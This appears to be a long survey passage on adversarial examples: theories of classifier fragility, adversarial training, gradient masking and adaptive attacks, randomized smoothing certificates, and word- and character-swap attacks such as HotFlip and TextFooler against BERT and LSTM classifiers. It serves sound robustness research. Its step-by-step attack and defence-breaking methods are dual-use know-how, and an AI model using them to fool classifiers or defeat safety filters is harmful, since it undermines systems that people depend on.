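Real data show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unmodified images when training examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full datasets. In their linear classifiers for digits, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely predict the label, while robust training did not. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The more accurate networks were easier to fool. In the study's fitted formula,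 each time the error rate halves, the change to the image needed to fool the network shrinks by the same amount.

The proof assumes a task for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, but people seem to be both when they classify photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. Fragile features don't always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

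The weakness in the artificial dataset depends on many weak clues and an attacker who can shift them all at once, not on images. A spam filter that adds up thousands of mildly suspicious words has the weak clues, but a spammer who can change only a few words can't shift them all.

### Too little data

Perhaps robust classifiers exist, but training sets are too small to learn them from. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes of points, one centred at $+\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Each point is its class's centre with normally distributed noise added to every coordinate.

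Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A developer who sees a single labelled point can use that point, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums over 10,000 inputs. A new point typically scores 10,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But the noise also makes the weights larger, which helps an attacker. The weights' absolute values sum to about 40,700, so changing each input by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score is enough to reduce the typical score to about zero.

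With 100 training points, averaging reduces the noise in the weights to 0.5. The typical score stays at 10,000, but the absolute weights sum to only about 10,100, so the attacker has to change each input by almost 1, the distance from either centre to the midpoint between them.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\epsilon$ is the most an attacker can change each one. With substantially fewer examples, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack. They saw signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10, where a network learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47 percent of the test images, even though it classified about 87 percent of unmodified test images correctly.

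How much extra data a robust classifier needs depends on the type of data. In a second artificial dataset, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding removes small changes. The researchers suggest that robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST for the same reason, as most of its pixels are almost black or white.

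The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) divides robust error into ordinary error and instability, where a classifier's answer changes when the input does. Developers can measure instability without knowing the correct answer, and Zhai and colleagues used unlabelled images to improve robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But extra data does not reliably fix the weakness. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

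Ilyas and colleagues point out that a shortage of data also can't explain the result of the relabelling experiment. If adversarial changes worked only because of noise in the weights, a new network could not learn from them to recognize real photographs.

### The geometry of many dimensions

In the explanations so far, the weakness comes from the model or its training set. Several papers, including *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), argue more pessimistically that any classifier, however it is built, must misclassify some points close to most inputs.

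High-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the surface. In a ball with 784 dimensions, 99.96 percent of the volume lies in the outermost 1 percent of the radius. A related property, called isoperimetry, concerns functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, such a function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere:

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/2}$$

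Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose it gets 1 percent of the sphere wrong. Then $f$ is zero on that 1 percent. If $m$ is the average of $f$, the inequality gives $0.01 \le 2e^{-dm^2/2}$, so $m$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 200/d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the average distance to an error is at most 0.06, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

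This argument doesn't depend on images or gradient descent, but it assumes that the data are spread out like points on a sphere, and real photographs may not be. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that natural images may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to a class. If they all lie deep inside the region of inputs assigned to that class, they may be far from its boundary even though most of the region is close to it. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, which would be impossible if there were a strict limit on robustness for those datasets.

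Geometry can also make a network fragile before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) claims that adversarial examples exist for convolutional image networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar claim for most convolutional networks. Since small input changes can flip an untrained network's labels, fragile patterns in training data can't be the whole cause of the weakness.

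### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use the same property of high-dimensional space to argue that most networks are too small to be robust. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and fits them so closely that it has memorized some of the noise in the labels. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

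$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$. By isoperimetry, this function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions. If $p$ is much smaller than $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits the labels.

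MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. A model with one parameter per image would have a Lipschitz constant of about 28, and lowering it to 1 would take 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke think the relevant dimension is smaller than the number of pixels, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways, and they estimate a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

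*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on one another. The law isn't specific to images. It sets a minimum size for a robust network, but training a network above that size won't necessarily make it robust.

This explanation also applies only to models that fit noise, which a developer can avoid by stopping training early. In Nakkiran's example, the task is to distinguish all-black from all-white squares with slight pixel noise, when 10 percent of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single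 pass through the data.

### More features than dimensions

The newest explanation is superposition. A hidden layer with 100 units has 100 dimensions, but it can represent more than 100 features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others.

For example, suppose a layer of 100 units stores 1,000 features, and each pair of feature directions has an overlap of either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker can raise the reading for one feature without changing that feature, by changing each of the other 999 by 0.01 and choosing the signs so that the interference adds up. The reading rises by 999 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1. If every feature had its own dimension, these changes would not affect the reading. Tiny changes add up as in the linear argument, but here they do so inside the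 network.

Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. In toy models, they could make a network more or less robust by changing the amount of superposition, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they tested only whether adversarial training changes superposition, and found that it does.

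*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on networks with a deliberately narrow layer, which forces features to overlap. Correlations in the data influenced how the features were arranged, and the arrangement determined which attacks worked. Networks trained on similar data would therefore have similar weak points, which is another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. The paper concludes that this overlap, called superposition, is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The linear digit classifiers confirm that it is not necessary, since they are vulnerable despite having no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

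The ResNet18 evidence can be read another way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. If so, the fall in superposition results from losing these features and may not be what makes the network robust. The paper also reports that the lost features had interfered with others more than the remaining ones did, so losing fragile features and reducing superposition may reinforce each other. Separating their effects would require changing superposition directly in a full-sized network without changing which features it uses. Superposition is possible in any network with hidden layers, whatever its inputs.

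### Which explanations can be true together?

Several of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the accurate classifier is linear, the weak inputs are fragile features, and the attack works because thousands of small shifts add up. The scarce-data explanation also fits, because Ilyas and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives up its fragile features learns less from each example and so should need more of them.

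The main difference between these explanations is what unlimited data would achieve. In the two-class model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough examples produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues no amount of data does. On the pessimistic geometric view, most inputs lie close to an error unless the classifier makes almost no errors. Each result is correct for the data distribution it assumes, but nobody has established which of those distributions real data most resemble. Human vision is some evidence against the strongest forms of the last two results, at least for photographs.

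## How far can training remove the weakness, and how is that measured?

On small photographs, training can remove much of the weakness but not all of it. In the usual test, an attacker can change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network then gets every test image wrong. The best network trained to resist such attacks gets 73.71 percent right, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Other defences seemed to do as well or better until someone attacked them properly.

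### Training on the worst input

In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image before the network learns from it. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the average is over images $x$ with labels $y$. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, while in the outer part the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

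For a linear classifier with two labels, the inner part has an exact solution. If the correct label is $y = \pm 1$, the worst change lowers $y\,g(x)$ by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with that amount subtracted from $y\,g(x)$ for every example. In the earlier example with 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the subtracted amount is 1.0, as large as a typical score. Training can reduce this amount only by shrinking weights, and it shrinks the weights that help classification least.

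Deep networks have no such formula, so developers use PGD, the attack with many small gradient steps, to search for the worst change. One round of training on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget of 8 brightness levels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, returning any colour value that leaves the budget.
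3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next time an image comes up, the network has changed, so the developer attacks it afresh from a new random point.

Step 3 might not lower the worst-case loss, because updating the weights also changes which perturbed input is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, one can ignore this shift and use the gradient at the worst input. Networks with ReLUs aren't smooth, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

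The search makes training take much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by nine. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, notes that this extra computation makes the method hard to scale up.

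Training with a faster search for adversarial examples can leave a network vulnerable to a stronger search, as with the FGSM-trained network whose accuracy against many small steps fell to zero. Training with a strong search can also fail if the network is small. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks could classify unmodified digits well, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

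Adversarial training worked well on MNIST when the network was large enough. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent to 6.4 percent after one FGSM step of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. After adversarial training, a network of the same design classified 98.8 percent of unmodified digits correctly, and 89.3 percent under PGD with 100 steps from 20 random starting points. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack slightly exceeded the 0.3 limit used in training. Adversarial training therefore protects against changes up to a particular size, and a developer who underestimates how far an attacker will alter the input may get little protection.

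### Defences that only stop the attack

If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network. But PGD only estimates the worst-case loss. A low estimate may mean that no harmful change exists, or that the gradient failed to lead PGD to one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it had already misled researchers about malware detectors in 2013.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partially, while keeping to the budgets set in the original papers.

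Thermometer encoding is a defence that masks gradients by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong at each step but still accurate enough to find adversarial examples.

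Other defences added randomness. One resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Its developers had written that an attack covering many more of these choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and used the average to guide their attack.

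| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans each image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the accuracy of either below its published figure. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 percent accuracy under attack. Adversarial training worked less well when combined with thermometer encoding, probably because the developers had trained the network against their own weak attack.

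### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious, because none of them could happen if the gradient attack were working properly.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradients beat attacks that do. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, images made on another network cut accuracy to 67 percent, but the developers' white-box attack left it at 80 percent.
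- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. An attacker who can move every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same grey square, yet Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.7.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

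A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore argue that every proposed defence must be tested against an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't count as a defence either, because a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

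Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60 percent accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever works on each image, and together the attacks succeed on seven, so the robust accuracy is 30 percent.

Even a thorough adaptive evaluation can only lower the estimate of a defence's robustness. One successful attack shows that the defence fails, but even if every attack tried so far has failed, another might succeed.

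### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Exact proof methods check every possible change, but in 2019 they could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 hidden values. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained certificates for much larger networks by changing how the network is used.

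Their method takes any classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed one. To classify an image, it adds random noise to many copies, runs $f$ on each and returns the most common label. The noise on each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ gives the winning label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change while the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is below

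$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

The proof for two labels asks which classifier would be easiest to fool, given that it returns the right label on 90 percent of noisy copies. The answer is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image towards that boundary by a distance $r$ lowers the probability of the right label to

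$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a move of 0.5, this gives $\Phi(1.28 - 1)$, or 61 percent. The right label keeps its majority until the move reaches 0.64. No classifier with the same probabilities can do worse, so the guarantee holds however complicated $f$ is. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

A developer can only estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which supports a radius of at most about $2.5\sigma$.

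More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unmodified images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
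| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used in their tests scored 78 percent on unmodified images. The certified radii are also small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by only a third of a brightness level, though a length of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 levels each. An attacker who may change every value by 4 levels can make a change of length 6.1. Certificates of this size therefore guarantee almost nothing against attacks that use the per-pixel budgets most researchers test.

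### The record on CIFAR-10

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and differ from one defence to the next, which makes defences hard to compare. Francesco Croce and colleagues started RobustBench in 2020 to provide a common test. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, one of which works without gradients. The leaderboard restricts which kinds of model it accepts to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks, and adds results from adaptive attacks when researchers submit them.

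The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 results have changed. Only the last row is current. All rows use the budget of 8 levels.

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The list from late 2020 also shows that some researchers had not learned the lesson of 2018. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 scored below 2 percent.

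Progress has since slowed. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that it was still first in June. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 levels, the record in mid-2024 was about 60 percent.

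MeanSparse, the runner-up on CIFAR-10, shows why a fixed test isn't enough, because its apparent gains disappeared under an attack adapted to it. MeanSparse is an extra operation that its developers inserted into the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training. The combination scored 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. The adaptive attack replaced the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding. This reduced accuracy to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 44.78 percent under AutoAttack and 42.25 percent under the adaptive attack, compared with 42.66 percent for the original network.

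*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63 percent on CIFAR-10 for a randomized network that has had no adversarial training. This result deserves the same caution, because it was measured with a general-purpose attack. The attack, a version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, averages each gradient over 20 random draws, which deals with the most obvious way randomness can mask a gradient. If the result survives attacks that outsiders design for this network, it will be the first real advance on the 2024 record. It will also be unusual, since the leading defences all rely on adversarial training.

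### Would more computing power finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which other models had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect artificial images, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

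where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however much the developer spends. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent.

According to the formula, earlier teams had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about 1 percentage point with the same amount of training computation. The 73.71 percent record took more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

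Beyond that, the computation required becomes impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates over about nine factors of ten from one family of networks and one small dataset, and better training methods could lower it. The absence of a higher score since 2024, however, gives no reason to think it too pessimistic. The researchers worry that if tiny photographs are this hard, making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

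Three members of the team also labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64 percent right. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 percent, close to the limit that the formula predicts.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or replaced it with something that looked like another class. The network's answers on these images were not mistakes under the definition of an adversarial example, because the correct label had changed. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and human accuracy to 96.46 percent.

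The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because the attacker designed the images to fool the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool the three human judges. Still, part of the error on the leaderboard arises because the limit on changes is too loose. Even when each colour value can change by at most 8 levels, an attacker facing a robust network sometimes makes the image look like a different animal.

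## Do text classifiers share the weakness, given that words cannot be changed by small amounts?

Text classifiers share the weakness, because an attacker can use the gradient to choose which tokens to replace. FGSM and PGD don't work on text without modification, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a token can't be changed by a small amount. The replacements are visible to readers, and researchers disagree about how many of the altered texts keep their original meaning.

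### From a gradient to a replacement word

A neural text classifier looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It then processes those numbers as an image classifier processes pixels, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for the embedding. An attacker can't follow that gradient freely, because almost none of the points it could lead to correspond to a word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, encountered this problem when they moved from images to text, because the set of legitimate embeddings is finite.

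He can still use the gradient to compare the words that do exist. If a token has the embedding $e$ and the loss has the gradient $g$ there, replacing the token with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(e') - \mathcal{L}(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

This is the same first-order expansion as for images, with the jump between two words in place of a small change. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (1, 0), and the gradient is (−2, 1). For a candidate at (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and the estimated rise is (−2)(−1) + (1)(1) = 3. For a candidate at (0.5, 0), the difference is (−0.5, 0), and the estimated rise is 1. The attacker would try the candidate at (0, 1) first.

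*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack classifiers that read text character by character. It represented each character as a row of zeros with a single one, and subtracted the derivative for the old character from the derivative for the new one. By the chain rule, this gives the same number as the formula above. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 100 allows 19,800 single replacements. One forward and one backward run of the model give estimates for all of them, while an attacker without the gradient would have to run the model on each.

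The attacker then has to run the model on the best candidates, because the estimates can be badly wrong. As with images, if the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the error for a jump of length $r$ is at most $Kr^2/2$. If $K = 4$ in the example, the candidate at (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 away, has an error of at most 0.5, so the loss must rise by between 0.5 and 1.5. The candidate at (0, 1) is about 1.41 away, so the error may be as large as 4, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of 1 to a rise of 7. On an image, an attacker who distrusts the estimate can take a shorter step, but in text he can only jump to another word. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, so he needs a new gradient after each replacement.

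### The first attacks with gradients

The early experiments used models that are old and small by today's standards. Papernot and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using about 2,000 training reviews and a dictionary of 10,000 words. For a word in a review, the attack found the direction in which each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding should move to change the label, then replaced the word with the dictionary word that best matched those directions. It repeated this for other words until the label changed.

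The network had classified all its training reviews correctly. The attack made it misclassify every one by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, or about one in eight, where the average review had 71.06 words. The network was already a weak classifier, scoring only 78.21 percent on reviews it had not seen.

The attack had no constraint to keep sentences natural. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", producing "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." No reader would take this for praise, so the classifier was wrong to change its label. The network had apparently learned to treat "excellent" as a sign of a good review wherever it appears. This is a fragile pattern like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, and an attacker can easily insert it.

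HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, needed smaller edits to fool a classifier that sorted news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The attack could change at most 10 percent of the characters, and no change could produce another word in the vocabulary. At each step, the search kept the ten most promising sequences of changes. The attack caused wrong answers with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of the items. When the confidence threshold was 50 percent, it changed 4.18 percent of the characters on average. In one item about the Soweto township, changing a single letter in "mood" moved the classifier from "world" with 57 percent confidence to "science and technology" with 95 percent confidence. Random letter changes were much less effective.

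People classified the same altered texts almost as accurately as the originals. The researchers gave crowd workers 600 news items, half of them altered, and the median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the originals and 85.71 percent on the altered ones. Readers easily correct a misspelling, but the network builds its representation of a word from the letters, and for many words one wrong letter moved that representation closer to other words than to the original. For example, the words nearest to "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral".

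HotFlip was far less successful at replacing whole words once it had to preserve meaning. Each new word had to have an embedding close to the old word's and the same part of speech, and it could not be a mere variant of the old word. With one or two replacements per sentence, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of them, a stronger word of praise made the classifier label an otherwise scathing sentence positive.

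### An attack without gradients

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the classifier's scores. It works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 synonyms and keep those with the same part of speech.
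3. Discard any synonym that makes the sentence too different from the original, according to a separate model that measures similarity.
4. If one of the remaining synonyms changes the label, use it and stop. If several do, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar.
5. Otherwise, use the synonym that lowers the score most, and move on to the next word.

The main target was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that developers fine-tune for tasks such as classification. The table shows results on 1,000 texts per task.

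| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

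TextFooler shows that hiding a text classifier's weights does not protect it, and neither would masking its gradients. It also shows that the errors are not a by-product of gradient search. The older networks did even worse. An LSTM's accuracy on full-length film reviews fell from 89.8 to 0.3 percent with 5.1 percent of the words changed.

The attack's success depends on which words it replaces, much as an attack on images depends on the direction of the change. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, still using the most damaging synonyms, BERT kept 68.3 percent accuracy on the film-review sentences and 80.8 percent on news topics.

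Two findings are less favourable to an attacker. Transfer was weak on full-length film reviews. When reviews were altered to fool one of three models, the other two still labelled them correctly 75 to 90 percent of the time. On fake news, the attack easily got real articles classified as fake but was much less successful at getting fake ones classified as real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

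### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, doubt that most of these texts should count as adversarial examples. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that labels the second version negative is arguably correct.

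Researchers asked people whether the altered texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Texts from an earlier synonym attack, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), averaged 2.70. Half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of the earlier attack's had more errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

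Jin and colleagues had also asked people whether the original and altered sentences were similar, and got higher scores, averaging 0.91 out of 1 for film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar just because they differ in a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning.

The team then ran TextFooler with stricter rules. They raised the minimum similarity for swapped words and whole sentences to levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning had not changed, and they rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The attack's success rates against BERT fell sharply.

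| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on swapped words, which is meant to preserve meaning, accounts for nearly all of the fall in the attack's success. Removing only the grammar check raised success on full-length reviews from 13.9 to 15.0 percent, while removing only the limit on swapped words raised it to 87.1 percent.

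So between one text in twenty and one in seven still has a version that means the same but gets the wrong label. For example, BERT called a sentence negative when it advised the reader to "skip the film", but positive when "film" was changed to "films". These rates are lower limits, because the attack swaps only single words and may miss combinations that work. A more thorough search raised the success rate on the single sentences from 10.6 to 12.0 percent, but needed about 160 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases.

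The strict rules also go beyond the definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that the correct label stay the same. A negative film review can lose some of its meaning and still be negative. Jin and colleagues altered film-review sentences to fool an LSTM, then had people label both versions. The labels agreed 92 percent of the time, so most of the altered sentences are valid by that definition.

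### What counts as small

For an image, a small change is one that people can't see. Morris and colleagues point out that no such change exists for text, because people can always tell two different strings apart. Researchers can instead limit the number of characters or words changed, the distance in meaning, the number of new grammatical errors, or how suspicious the result looks to a reader. A change can stay within one of these limits and exceed another. A misspelling alters few characters but adds a spelling error, and a good paraphrase may keep the meaning while replacing nearly every word.

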